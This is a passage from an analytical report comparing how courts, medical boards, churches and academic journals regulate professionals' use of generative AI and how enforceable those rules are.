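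An article in The Texas Lawbook raises a practical objection to a rule proposed by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans. The rule would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text. The author called this redundant and warned of satellite litigation, meaning side disputes that have little to do with the case. An opponent could challenge the certificate and demand to know how a lawyer drafted a brief that contains no errors. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected.

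The record of penalties supports Black on the question of power. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, ordered a lawyer to pay the other side $1,000 over fake citations from ChatGPT. *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (The Denver Gazette, 2026) reports that the judges relied on the existing ban on frivolous arguments. The court approved an AI rule nine months later.

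Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, explained why in comments to Reuters, relayed by InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). He acknowledged that lawyers must already check their filings but said that the court keeps receiving filings they have not checked. Ambrogi similarly answers those who call new rules unnecessary by remarking that plenty of lawyers "have been proving them wrong". This shows that lawyers break the existing duty, but it gives little reason to expect them to keep a restated one. A reminder helps people who did not know that chatbots invent cases, but the Colorado authors consider this close to common knowledge by now.

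Two other arguments for AI-specific rules are better. First, conduct rules bind only lawyers, while many fabricated citations come from people who represent themselves. A court's filing rule applies to both. Second, a specific rule can settle points on which the general duties are unclear, such as whether typing confidential information into a chatbot counts as disclosing it, or whether a lawyer must tell the court about AI use. The general duties are probably enough to punish a lawyer for a fabricated citation, but it is much less clear that they are enough to deal with self-represented litigants, confidentiality or disclosure to the court.

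A New York City Bar Association committee wants to go further than either state. It has called for a national framework within the American Bar Association's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Each state would then have to adopt the framework separately.

### Filing rules in 2026

Courts changed their rules on filings faster than licensing authorities changed their rules on conduct. Florida's supreme court acted on its own motion on 28 May 2026, and its rule took effect 18 days later, while the public could still comment on it. Under the court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, people who sign a document now also represent to the court that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

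The rule does not mention AI, so a court applying it does not have to ask how the signer wrote the document. Signers vouch for the merits of a document only "to the best of" their knowledge, information and belief, but the item on legal authorities has no such qualification. A person who honestly believed that a case invented by a chatbot was real has therefore still made a false representation, although the judge can consider the mistake when choosing a penalty.

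A companion order, the Florida Supreme Court's *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), bars the state's lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification rules. Several had done so, including the Fifteenth Judicial Circuit in Palm Beach County, whose order required disclosure of generative AI. The supreme court called these orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they created for people who file in more than one county.

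Connecticut's state judges kept AI in the text of their rule, which now requires lawyers and self-represented people to independently verify the citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces for them. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violators risk sanctions that end the case. The rule is broader than Florida's because it covers evidence, and an AI-generated image or summary of records can mislead a court as badly as a false citation.

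The Tenth Circuit regulates the process of checking filings as well as the result. Its judges approved a rule on 20 November 2026 under which lawyers and self-represented parties will certify that a human has checked the filing. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes it as the first such rule in a federal appeals court. The check must confirm that the cited authorities exist, that the quotations are accurate, and that the decisions support the argument that relies on them, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026).

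The last item is less precise than the others, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, but lawyers routinely argue about whether a case supports a proposition. If a lawyer skips the human check and the brief happens to be correct, nobody else will know. The court will probably discover most breaches as Florida's courts did, through a false citation, and the lawyer will then have made a false statement in the certificate as well as the original error.

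New York combines a binding rule with advice. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, which applies to civil and criminal cases from 1 June. According to a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026), lawyers may use AI without disclosing it, but they must "carefully review the paper" and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

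On 26 October the court system's AI committee added a guide for attorneys. 何 (2026) reports in *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* that, under the guide, lawyers should independently verify every fact, quotation and claim from an AI tool, using established databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. They should look for hidden bias and keep a written record of their checks. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) confirms that disclosure is optional.

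The written record is the most interesting part for enforcement, because checking otherwise leaves no trace. A judge who found one false citation could ask to see the record and learn whether the lawyer had made a single slip or had checked nothing. Because the record is only advised, however, mostly lawyers who were already careful will keep one.

| Court | What the filer must do | Disclosure of AI use | Stated penalty |
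|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut state courts | Verify citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced | None reported | Sanctions that can end the case |
| Florida state courts | Represent that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not required; lower courts may not require it | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, legal fees |
| Tenth Circuit (from January 2027) | Certify that a human checked authorities, quotations and support for the argument | AI use allowed; no separate statement reported | Loss of the affected issue, striking the document, dismissal or affirmance, money, discipline |
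| New York state courts | Review the paper and make sure that it contains nothing fabricated | Not required | Existing sanctions for false or frivolous filings |

These penalties differ mainly in whom they affect. Reprimands and fines fall on the lawyer. If the Tenth Circuit treats an issue as waived or dismisses an appeal, the client is harmed, even if the client didn't know the lawyer used a chatbot. The court can sanction the lawyer, the party or both. The risk of such harm gives clients a reason to question their lawyers about AI, and the harm itself may expose a careless lawyer to a malpractice claim. New York's existing rule on frivolous conduct is milder, with a cap of $10,000 for a single occurrence.

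The recent trend is towards requiring less disclosure of AI use. A lawyer who carefully checks an AI-drafted brief and does not mention the tool has harmed nobody, and readers cannot reliably tell that AI was used. A disclosure rule would therefore mostly catch lawyers who also filed something false, and a verification rule already covers them. Some courts still require disclosure, and California's guidance tells lawyers to check for such requirements before filing.

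### Why the federal judiciary stalled

The federal courts have also tried to write a national AI rule, but for evidence rather than lawyers' filings. In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that works for the federal judiciary, approved a draft called Rule 707. The draft was meant to subject AI-generated evidence to the reliability test that judges already apply to human experts (Snell & Wilmer, *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, 2025). An expert has to show that reliable methods produced the opinion. Without the new rule, a party could perhaps avoid that test by offering a program's conclusion without an expert.

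The drafters had difficulty describing the evidence that the rule should cover. The draft referred to "machine-generated evidence", which would ordinarily include a thermometer reading or the time stamp on an email, so they exempted "simple scientific instruments". According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, many commentators found the exemption vague and unnecessary, and the committee's leaders were open to deleting it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed replacing the main phrase with "computer-generated conclusions". Her version depends on how the output is used at trial, so a court would not have to decide what kind of software produced it.

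Drafters who try to name AI directly face the same problem. New York's Part 161 begins its definition with "a machine-based system", and California's guidance points out that research databases and document software contain some AI even when nobody labels them that way. The California drafters responded by defining "generative artificial intelligence" to include "any current or future computational system that generates outputs, recommendations, or actions", which covers a spreadsheet. Such a broad definition does little harm in a document that only advises, but in a rule that decides whether evidence is admissible, every party with something to gain would litigate what it covers.

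Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* gives two further causes. Litigators and judges worried about the burden of extra hearings, and rulemaking is slow compared with the technology. A federal rule usually takes about three years. It has to pass an advisory committee, a standing committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has months to block it. Critics also feared that the draft would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". By November 2026 officials were close to shelving the project.

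Local rules avoid most of these steps. The Tenth Circuit opened its draft rule to comment on 18 September and received only a few responses. The rule will take effect a little over three months after that date. Its subject was also much easier, because everyone agrees that a brief should not cite nonexistent cases.

### Rules for judges and court staff

Courts have also written internal rules for their judges, over whom they have less control than over lawyers. In July 2025, California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted two texts that divide the subject in an unusual way.

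Rule 10.430 is binding on California courts. Any court that does not prohibit generative AI must adopt a policy on it, and the deadline was 15 December 2025. The policy must cover staff in all their work, and judges in tasks outside their role of deciding cases. It must ban entering confidential information into public AI systems, ban uses that unlawfully discriminate, and require people to take reasonable steps to verify AI output. It must also require disclosure when a written, visual or audio work that the court gives to the public consists entirely of AI output.

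Standard 10.80 covers judges when they decide cases. Much of its content is the same, but it uses "should", which marks a non-binding recommendation in California's court rules. On disclosure, it recommends only that judges consider whether to tell the public about AI-generated content. A judge who drafts a ruling with a chatbot therefore has only recommendations to follow, although a clerk who drafts a press release with one is bound by a mandatory policy. Judicial independence probably explains the difference, since administrators who could dictate how judges reach decisions would have a power over outcomes that most legal systems deliberately withhold.

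A colleague might notice a clerk's breach, as might the court's technology department, which can see what runs on the court's own machines. The court, as employer, could then discipline the clerk. The losing party and the appeal court are the most likely to notice a breach in a judge's ruling, and the losing party has good reason to look up the cases it cites. An appeal court can reverse the ruling, but a reversal doesn't penalize the judge.

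Complaints about California judges go to the state's Commission on Judicial Performance, which can admonish or censure a judge and can order removal, subject to review by the state's supreme court. Since Standard 10.80 creates no binding duty, the commission would have to rely on the binding Code of Judicial Ethics, much as a bar authority relies on the duty of competence. The commission does not ordinarily treat a mistake of law as misconduct, so it might treat an invented precedent in a ruling as a simple error unless someone could show how it got there.

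New York has one interim policy for judges and other court employees, issued in October 2025 and described in Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025). It covers every device the court system owns and any other device used for court work. Users must complete training and may use only approved AI products. An advisory committee of more than 40 judges, administrators, lawyers, academics and officials (New York State Unified Court System, 2026) wrote the policy and later produced the guide for attorneys.

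Breaches are easier to identify under New York's approved list than under California's standard, because a product is either on the list or not. The court system can also check its own devices but not a judge's home computer, where the policy also applies. Administrators can discipline staff, but many New York judges are elected, and only the State Commission on Judicial Conduct can bring a case to admonish, censure or remove a judge. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* concludes that the interim policy and Part 161 both largely reflect existing duties of judges and lawyers, and that it is still unclear how courts will enforce those duties.

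The judiciary of England and Wales issued a position statement on AI in October 2026. It had first issued guidance to individual judges in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. Under that guidance, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published. The guidance recommends against using AI for legal research and analysis but accepts it for summaries and administrative work. Judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

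A breach is very hard to discover, because a party who suspects that a chatbot did a judge's research has no right to an answer. The guidance relies on judges to report their own accidental disclosures of confidential information to a senior judge and the Judicial Office. Members of the public can complain to the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office, but it handles personal conduct and cannot review decisions. Penalties range from formal advice to removal, which for judges of the High Court and above requires an address by both Houses of Parliament.

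## What the rules say: medical boards and religious bodies

Medical boards have much the same powers over physicians as state supreme courts have over lawyers, but they have written far less about AI and have no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who checks every case cited in a brief. Churches have strong powers over their employees and much weaker ones over everyone else. Their texts on AI range from a bishop's decree to a remark by the pope.

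### The FSMB's advice to physicians and boards

The main American text on physicians' use of AI is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). An ethics committee with members from nine state boards and two outside experts wrote it, and delegates from the member boards adopted it that April. It starts from the premise that new tools don't change a physician's duties. Physicians are responsible for how they use AI, and the FSMB wants boards to hold them accountable for any harm.

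A physician who prescribes a drug that an AI tool recommended should be able to explain why it suits the patient. Prescribing it only because the tool recommended it may fall below the standard of care (the care that a reasonably competent physician would give), even if the patient recovers. A physician who prescribes something else should write down the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. The FSMB would still allow a tool so complex that no one can trace how it reached a recommendation, as long as the physician can offer a reasonable interpretation of the output.

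Whichever drug the physician chooses, the patient's record should therefore note how the physician used the AI. With these notes, a board investigating a complaint could follow the physician's reasoning and see that AI was used, which is usually not visible. But a physician who consults a chatbot on a phone between appointments probably writes nothing, and the board then has no reason to ask about AI.

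State boards can more easily enforce the FSMB's guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. Physicians must check that these drafts are accurate. Inadequate record-keeping was the basis of 6% of all disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019, so boards already have a charge to bring against a physician who signs a false AI-written note.

The advice on patients is more ambitious. It says physicians should get a patient's consent before applying an AI tool to their care, tell them when and how they use AI, and explain what the tool can and cannot do. Where AI drafts notes, sorts messages and flags test results, following this advice literally would take up much of each appointment. The FSMB seems aware of this, since it asks boards to write disclosure guidelines that avoid "unnecessary administrative burden".

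The FSMB recommends that medical boards' scrutiny of AI rise with the risk to patients, with scheduling software getting the least and tools that work more like a physician the most. It says boards should keep their authority to discipline physicians for misusing AI and check how their state's law defines the practice of medicine, but should not regulate the tools themselves, which is outside their powers. The FSMB also advises against rules for particular applications, because the technology would change faster than the rules. It prefers to rely on four long-standing principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

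In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this is deliberately imprecise. Imprecision can work when a tribunal fills in the meaning, as American courts did with antitrust law, but a tribunal can do this only if it has cases to hear.

The report is not binding by itself. In its *Public Policy Compendium*, the FSMB describes its policies as intended to give guidance and encourage consistency among boards. A board can give the advice force by adopting a rule under its powers in the state's medical practice act, which normally involves public notice and comment, or by bringing a case under the existing law on unprofessional conduct and treating the advice as evidence of what a competent physician would have done.

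### What state boards have adopted

The Oregon Medical Board adopted a statement, *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* (2024), the same month as the FSMB. The board expects physicians to have "basic AI literacy", warns them against relying too heavily on AI, and recommends that they become "tech-fluent". It still holds them responsible for the care they provide, and the statement mentions no penalty specific to AI.

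The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (November 2024) is a single page made up largely of sentences from Oregon's statement and the FSMB's report, and it mentions no penalties either. The board went further in August 2025, when it revised the policy as the *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice*. Patients now "must be informed" when AI is used in their care, and a new enforcement section lists letters of concern, reprimands, fines, mandatory retraining, and suspension or revocation of the licence.

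This reads like an enforceable rule, but it is a policy, and its legal footing is less certain than its tone suggests. The penalties come from the state's Medical Practice Act, which requires physicians to practise with reasonable skill and safety. The board writes that failing to understand or oversee AI "could constitute" unprofessional conduct under that act. A physician who misdiagnosed a patient by trusting a bad tool would have little defence. One who gave good care but never mentioned the AI could argue that the board had created a new duty without adopting a rule. No such dispute seems to have arisen.

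The only clear example of a medical board writing AI into its own binding rules comes from Mississippi and predates ChatGPT. The Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure's *30 Miss. Code. R. 2635-13.2* (2019) defines complementary and alternative medicine, with examples that include hydration by intravenous drip, stem cell therapy and "utilization of Artificial Intelligence". A companion rule, *30 Miss. Code. R. 2635-13.4*, requires physicians to obtain written informed consent before using any such therapy. The board's *Administrative Code* (2026) classes breaches of the chapter as unprofessional conduct.

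Read literally, the Mississippi rule requires a physician to get the patient's signature before asking an AI tool about a diagnosis. But the chapter defines alternative methods as those that are not conventional, and a method counts as conventional if American hospitals generally provide it or it meets the accepted standard of care. Four in five physicians now use AI, so most of that use has probably become conventional, and a physician could argue that the rule no longer covers it. The wording has a high degree of obligation and names AI expressly, but what it requires in 2026 is unclear.

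Texas has the firmest duties, set by its legislature. Under *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, health care practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and review every AI-created record according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. State agencies must investigate any credible allegation of a violation. A regulator may suspend or revoke a licence only after three violations, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties from the first, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. According to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians in *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, a second law requires a clear written disclosure by the date of treatment, except in emergencies.

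The Washington Medical Commission has been working on its AI policy the longest. In the summer of 2024, a committee recommended sending a draft to the state's health department for review. Two years later the commission was still considering the draft, along with a separate statement that only a human can hold a medical licence. Both texts would be advisory under Washington's administrative procedure law.

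| State | Text | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Board statement, 2024 | Use AI responsibly and understand it | None specific to AI |
| New Mexico | Board policy, 2024, revised 2025 | Oversee AI and tell patients about it | Up to loss of licence, under the Medical Practice Act |
| Mississippi | Board rule, 2019 | Written consent where AI use counts as alternative medicine | Discipline for unprofessional conduct |
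| Texas | State statute, 2025 | Review AI-written records and disclose diagnostic use | Civil penalties; licence at risk after three violations |
| Washington | Draft policy, since 2024 | Keep final authority over care and answer for AI errors | None of its own; advisory |

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest voluntary association of American physicians, objects to a provision of the Washington draft that would make physicians fully responsible for harm from an AI tool, even if the tool malfunctioned or their employer required them to use it. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) quotes its chief executive, John Whyte, who argues that this would treat AI differently from every other medical product and give physicians a reason to use it "as little as possible, or not at all". The AMA wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent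 it, which would often be the developer or the hospital.

The AMA has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but its objection is a good one. A lawyer can check all of a chatbot's citations in an afternoon. To discover that an update had made an image-reading tool less accurate, a radiologist would have to read every scan as if the tool did not exist. The Washington draft therefore takes a principle that suits fabricated citations and applies it to errors that a careful professional might never catch. The FSMB's wording, that physicians should answer for "any harms that occur", has the same weakness, although its advice to match scrutiny to the risk leaves a board more discretion.

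### No American case, and one Dutch warning

No American medical board seems to have publicly disciplined a physician over the use of AI, whereas lawyers have been disciplined for it. Physicians may be behaving well or boards may be lax, but AI-related cases may also be going unrecognised or unpublished. Boards describe cases by the type of misconduct, so a physician who signed a false note from an AI scribe might appear in the records under poor documentation. Some outcomes, such as letters of concern, are often confidential. Patients, who make many of the complaints, usually don't know whether AI played a part in their care. Sherman asked regulators whether their process would recognise an AI-related complaint if one arrived tomorrow.

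A disclosure rule such as the one in Texas would help patients connect a bad outcome with AI, but only if physicians obeyed it. The patients of a physician who breaks the rule are the least likely to find out that AI was used. Hospital software can partly make up for this, because many systems log who opened which tool and when. A board can demand these records, but it still needs a reason to look.

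*Arts krijgt waarschuwing van tuchtcollege voor onzorgvuldig AI-gebruik* (van den Elsen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Dutch disciplinary tribunal warned a doctor who had made mistakes in medical advice and had used AI carelessly in the process. A warning is the lightest penalty a Dutch medical tribunal can impose, below a reprimand, a fine, suspension and removal from the register. Because the case involved both mistakes and careless AI use, it doesn't establish that a tribunal would punish careless use that led to no mistake. It does suggest that a medical tribunal can apply ordinary professional standards to AI use once someone brings a complaint.

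### Georgia's bill and Georgia's board

Georgia's House Bill 887 would have barred health care decisions based solely on AI output and required the Georgia Composite Medical Board to adopt rules with disciplinary standards for physicians who misuse AI. Legal commentary sometimes describes these requirements as law. For example, a 2024 law-firm note on JD Supra reported that the state had enacted the bill earlier that year.

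Georgia's HB887 never became law. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *GA HB887* (2024) records that a single Democrat introduced the bill on 9 January 2024, and that it had its second reading two days later and died in the House technology committee. BillTrack50's *GA HB887* (2024) lists it as dead on 28 March. Georgia's board therefore has no duty under the bill to write AI standards, and anyone relying on the law-firm note would wrongly conclude that it does.

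If it had passed, the board might well have struggled to apply it. *Underfunded Georgia medical board can't keep up on complaints against doctors* (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026), an Atlanta Journal-Constitution investigation, ranked Georgia's board next to last among the states for serious disciplinary actions. State auditors had warned in 2020 that the board lacked the staff and money to do its job. According to the reporters, the governor and legislature have largely ignored calls for significantly more funding, including in 2026.

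In one of their cases, two state medical boards reached different conclusions about the same operation. A dermatologist in Georgia operated on a 13-year-old boy's chest for a condition that usually goes away without treatment, and left him disfigured. North Carolina's board, which had also licensed the doctor, found that he should never have operated on a patient that young and had not properly informed the family or documented the procedure. It issued a disciplinary order in October 2025, and he made his licence there inactive. Georgia, where he mainly practises and performed the operation, found nothing that merited public discipline. Tennessee had reprimanded him in a separate matter in 2023.

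Georgia's board has the power to discipline its own licensees for treating patients badly, so a lack of legal authority is an unlikely explanation. A lack of money is plausible, but so is reluctance to punish, and this case alone is not enough to tell them apart. The board did have some new funds. GOSBSLP's *Capitol Watch* (2024), a newsletter for school speech therapists, lists $4.6 million for the board in the state budget for fiscal year 2025, partly to hire investigators. Two years later, the reporters found that the board still could not keep up with complaints.

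This matters for any AI rule a medical board might adopt, even though it doesn't concern AI directly. A board that doesn't publicly discipline the surgeon of a disfigured child is unlikely to investigate whether a physician told a patient about an AI scribe. Fifty boards could adopt New Mexico's policy word for word and differ enormously in how often they enforced it.

AI may also make some boards better at their work. North Dakota's board has bought an AI tool to assist its investigations, and Sherman described an FSMB tool that summarises and ranks incoming complaints. He says summarising a set of medical records used to take an investigator a weekend. For a board short of investigators, such tools could matter more than an AI policy would, if the summaries are accurate. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a group to draft recommendations for boards on AI in medical practice.

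### The Vatican decree

Vatican City State's guidelines on AI, formally Decree No. DCCII, came into force on 1 January 2025. Unlike most church statements on AI, they have legal form, because the Pontifical Commission that issued them is the city state's legislature.

Catholic World Report's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law* (2025) describes the main prohibitions. The city state's institutions may not use AI to:

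- draw conclusions about people that lead to discrimination;
- manipulate people subliminally in ways that cause physical or psychological harm;
- shut out people with disabilities;
- create social inequalities or violate human dignity;
- compromise the security of the state;
- conflict with the pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the Vatican's institutional activities.

The drafters took inspiration from the European Union's AI law, which helps explain why the list reads more like a government's regulation of AI systems than a code for staff. For example, it covers subliminal manipulation, which most employees using a chatbot are unlikely to engage in. The vaguer items would also be hard to apply, since two informed Catholics could disagree about whether a particular use of AI conflicts with the mission of the Church.

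Other parts of the decree are more practical. AI-generated content must carry the label "IA", for *intelligenza artificiale*. A missing label is easy to prove if other evidence shows that the content came from AI. Vatican City State's *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* adds that people may challenge the incorrect use of their data, that AI must not limit doctors' freedom to decide, and that hiring with AI must be transparent and free of discrimination.

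The decree covers the city state but not the whole Roman Curia, the departments through which the pope governs the worldwide Church. It may therefore not apply to a Curia official who drafts a letter to bishops with a chatbot, and it does not apply to parish priests in Chicago or in most of Rome.

The five members of the commission on AI come from the city state's legal office, its telecommunications and information systems department, and its security services. Sister Raffaella Petrini, president of the Governorate, which administers the city state, appointed them for three-year terms, according to Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Besides monitoring AI, they draft the implementing laws, give opinions on proposed experiments and identify risks. They have the technical access to find out what systems the city state runs, but they are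 not independent, because they monitor the administration that employs them and its president can replace them.

The implementing laws, which were to set any penalties, were due by the end of 2025. In a 2026 comparison of Catholic AI policies, The Pillar still described them as "eventual laws", so the commission appears to have missed the deadline.

### Six Catholic dioceses

Each Catholic bishop governs his own diocese under the Vatican and can write his own AI rules, so neighbouring dioceses can have very different ones. The Pillar compared five US dioceses. The archbishop of Aracaju, in north-eastern Brazil, has since issued rules on AI in his archdiocese's communications (Monasa Narjara, *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications*).

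| Diocese | Permission | First drafts | Labelling | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biloxi | Supervisor's express authorisation | Barred | Required, showing how AI was used | No access to financial, donor or meeting information, email, calendars, or anything about minors | None reported |
| Paterson | Allowed with human review | No ban reported | None reported | No confidential meeting information without clearance; nothing that breaches clergy confidentiality | None reported |
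| Los Angeles | Allowed through an archdiocesan email account | No ban reported | Required of students | No confidential information | None for the violation itself |
| Orange | Allowed for a wide range of tasks | Allowed for many materials, including bulletins and children's videos | None reported | No use that violates privacy | None reported |
| Denver | Names ChatGPT and a Microsoft transcription tool as permitted | Allowed for emails and lesson plans | None reported | No confidential information; no tools that train on archdiocesan data | None reported |
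| Aracaju | Allowed as an aid for backgrounds, layouts and similar design work | No general ban reported | Required for all AI content | None reported | None reported |

The American policies agree mainly on confidentiality and human review, but differ on how much of the work AI may do. An employee in Orange may use AI to help plan a liturgy or create a podcast, while one in Biloxi needs permission to use it to proofread a letter. Orange and Denver both exclude AI from moral and theological decisions and from pastoral care.

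Biloxi's policy is the strictest, but only parts of it would be easy to enforce. The rule that a supervisor must authorise AI use would be easy to check, because both the supervisor and the employee know whether permission was given. The ban on first drafts would be harder to enforce, because an employee who rewrites a chatbot's draft leaves much the same document as one who starts from a blank page. The diocese seems to recognise the problem of detection in its schools, where teachers may not use AI to judge whether a student's work came from AI.

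Two of the other dioceses have provisions that would help an investigator more than Biloxi's ban. Paterson requires staff to store and archive all AI output under its record retention rules. New York only advises lawyers to keep a record of their checks, but Paterson's archive is compulsory, so a gap in it is a breach that a supervisor can find. Los Angeles requires employees to log in to AI tools with an archdiocesan email address. Its technical staff may monitor what people type, so the archdiocese can see a breach of confidentiality as it happens, at least on its own accounts.

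The Aracaju rules address a different worry, the faking of clergy. They forbid using AI to imitate the face or voice of a bishop, priest or deacon in ways that could pass for the real person, or to place clergy in situations that never occurred. A human must review AI-assisted artwork before publication. The ban on fakes is much easier to police than a ban on drafting because a fake image has to circulate to do any harm, and the priest in it knows he never posed for it and has good reason to complain. However, the archbishop addressed the ban to the "entire people of God" of his archdiocese, many of whom hold no office he could take away.

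### Why a sermon leaves little trace

Leo XIV's request that priests write their own homilies is the best-known Catholic statement on AI at work, but it has the weakest legal form. He made it in February 2026 during a question-and-answer session with the clergy of Rome. He also told them not to chase "likes" on platforms such as TikTok, according to Axios' *The pope moves to police AI*. Under canon law, a law comes into being only when the legislator promulgates it, or formally publishes it as law. The bishop of Biloxi promulgated his AI policy by decree. The pope could have done the same for the whole Church, or for Rome alone as its bishop, but he chose to give advice.

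He may have had good reasons, since a ban would have been very hard to enforce. A priest usually prepares a homily alone, often on his own computer, and delivers it aloud. The congregation hears it once, and many parishes keep no text. Even a recording is weak evidence, because a priest who reads out an AI draft adds his own voice, pauses and asides. Parishioners might notice that his homilies suddenly sound generic, but they can't prove why.

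Copying from another preacher is easier to expose than using a chatbot. In 2021 listeners noticed that a sermon by the newly elected president of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, closely followed one by his predecessor. Recordings of both were online, so anyone could compare them. The new president apologised, though his predecessor had given him permission to use the material. A chatbot composes a new text for each request, so there is no earlier sermon to find. A preacher who quotes a saint's non-existent letter could still be caught by the false citation, as a lawyer could, but a homily has no opposing side with a reason to check it.

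Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 annual meeting passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which urges people to use these tools honestly and with respect for human dignity. The resolution does not bind congregations, which govern themselves and hire and dismiss their own pastors. The convention therefore resembles a voluntary association such as the American Bar Association. Its main penalty is to end its cooperation with a church, as it did in 2023 with Saddleback Church in California over women serving as pastors. It seems unlikely to use this penalty because a pastor had help from a chatbot.

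The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is far more centralised. In March 2024 it issued principles for its own use of AI, grouped under spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. The church commits to using AI to support people's connection with God, not replace it, and to making clear when people are dealing with AI. These are mainly promises about its own conduct, which its leaders can carry out through its staff. Even a church this centralised has less control over preaching, because ordinary members give most of the talks at Sunday services, unpaid and by invitation, and can't be removed from a post for reading out a chatbot's talk.

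### Employers and churchwide norms

An employer's policy has practical advantages over a norm for a whole church. The employer owns the accounts and often the devices, so it can limit which tools people use and examine what they did. Supervisors know their employees' work and can notice when it changes. Penalties can rise from a conversation to a written warning to dismissal, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for regulators. Courts in the United States also largely stay out of disputes over whom a church employs as a minister, which gives religious employers unusually wide discretion over clergy.

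A churchwide norm has to cover everyone from salaried officials to volunteers, in countries with different laws, and it depends on local leaders to notice breaches. A bishop who wants to remove a parish priest must show that the priest's ministry has become harmful or ineffective, and then find a replacement, which many dioceses would struggle to do. An employer's advantages in enforcing rules apply mostly to office work. A diocese can check the prompts a priest types into its own chatbot account, but he can still write his homily at home with a different chatbot.

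Catholic bishops can make the pope's advice binding on an individual priest. If a bishop learned that a priest relied on AI for his homilies, he could formally order the priest to stop. Under canon law, a priest who keeps disobeying a lawful order after a warning is liable to penalties that include loss of office. The bishop would still have to find out about the AI use, most likely from the priest himself.

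## Journal disclosure rules compared with measured AI use

Journal articles stay in searchable databases, so researchers can compare what journals ask of authors with what appears in millions of papers. Nobody can do this for medical consultations, legal advice or homilies. Most homilies, for example, are not preserved.

### What the rules have in common

Journals mostly agree that an AI tool cannot be an author, that authors must disclose their use of AI, and that human authors are responsible for everything in the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals copy, took this position in 2023, and the large publishers followed. The usual argument is that a program cannot approve a final manuscript or answer for misconduct, so people must. *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan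 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of 11 medical journals and these two organisations, and found much less guidance on AI in data analysis and peer review, or on how journals should enforce their rules.

Journals also disagree about what a disclosure should contain. Some accept a sentence in the acknowledgements, while others want the tool's version and the prompts. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers publish in English, writes in the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that the Association for Computing Machinery asks authors for every AI chat related to the research. IOP Publishing only encourages authors to be transparent, according to *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) in Physics World, a magazine it owns. The Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions asks for no disclosure, because its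 editors cannot screen for AI consistently.

### 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers

In the largest test of these rules, He and Bu (2025) of Peking University compared the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citations, with 5.2 million papers that appeared between January 2021 and June 2025. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published their study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, in 2026.

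He and Bu collected the policies by hand in January 2025. One LLM sorted them into four classes, a second LLM checked the sorting, and people settled the disagreements. He and Bu counted only rules on authors' use of AI in writing, so a journal that regulated only reviewers' use of AI was classed as having no policy. They found that 3,556 journals required disclosure, 27 banned AI-written papers, 2 allowed AI without disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. About 70% therefore had a policy, and by October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Because bans and fully open policies were rare, they compared journals that had any policy with journals that had none. In practice this comparison tests disclosure rules and provides almost no evidence about bans.

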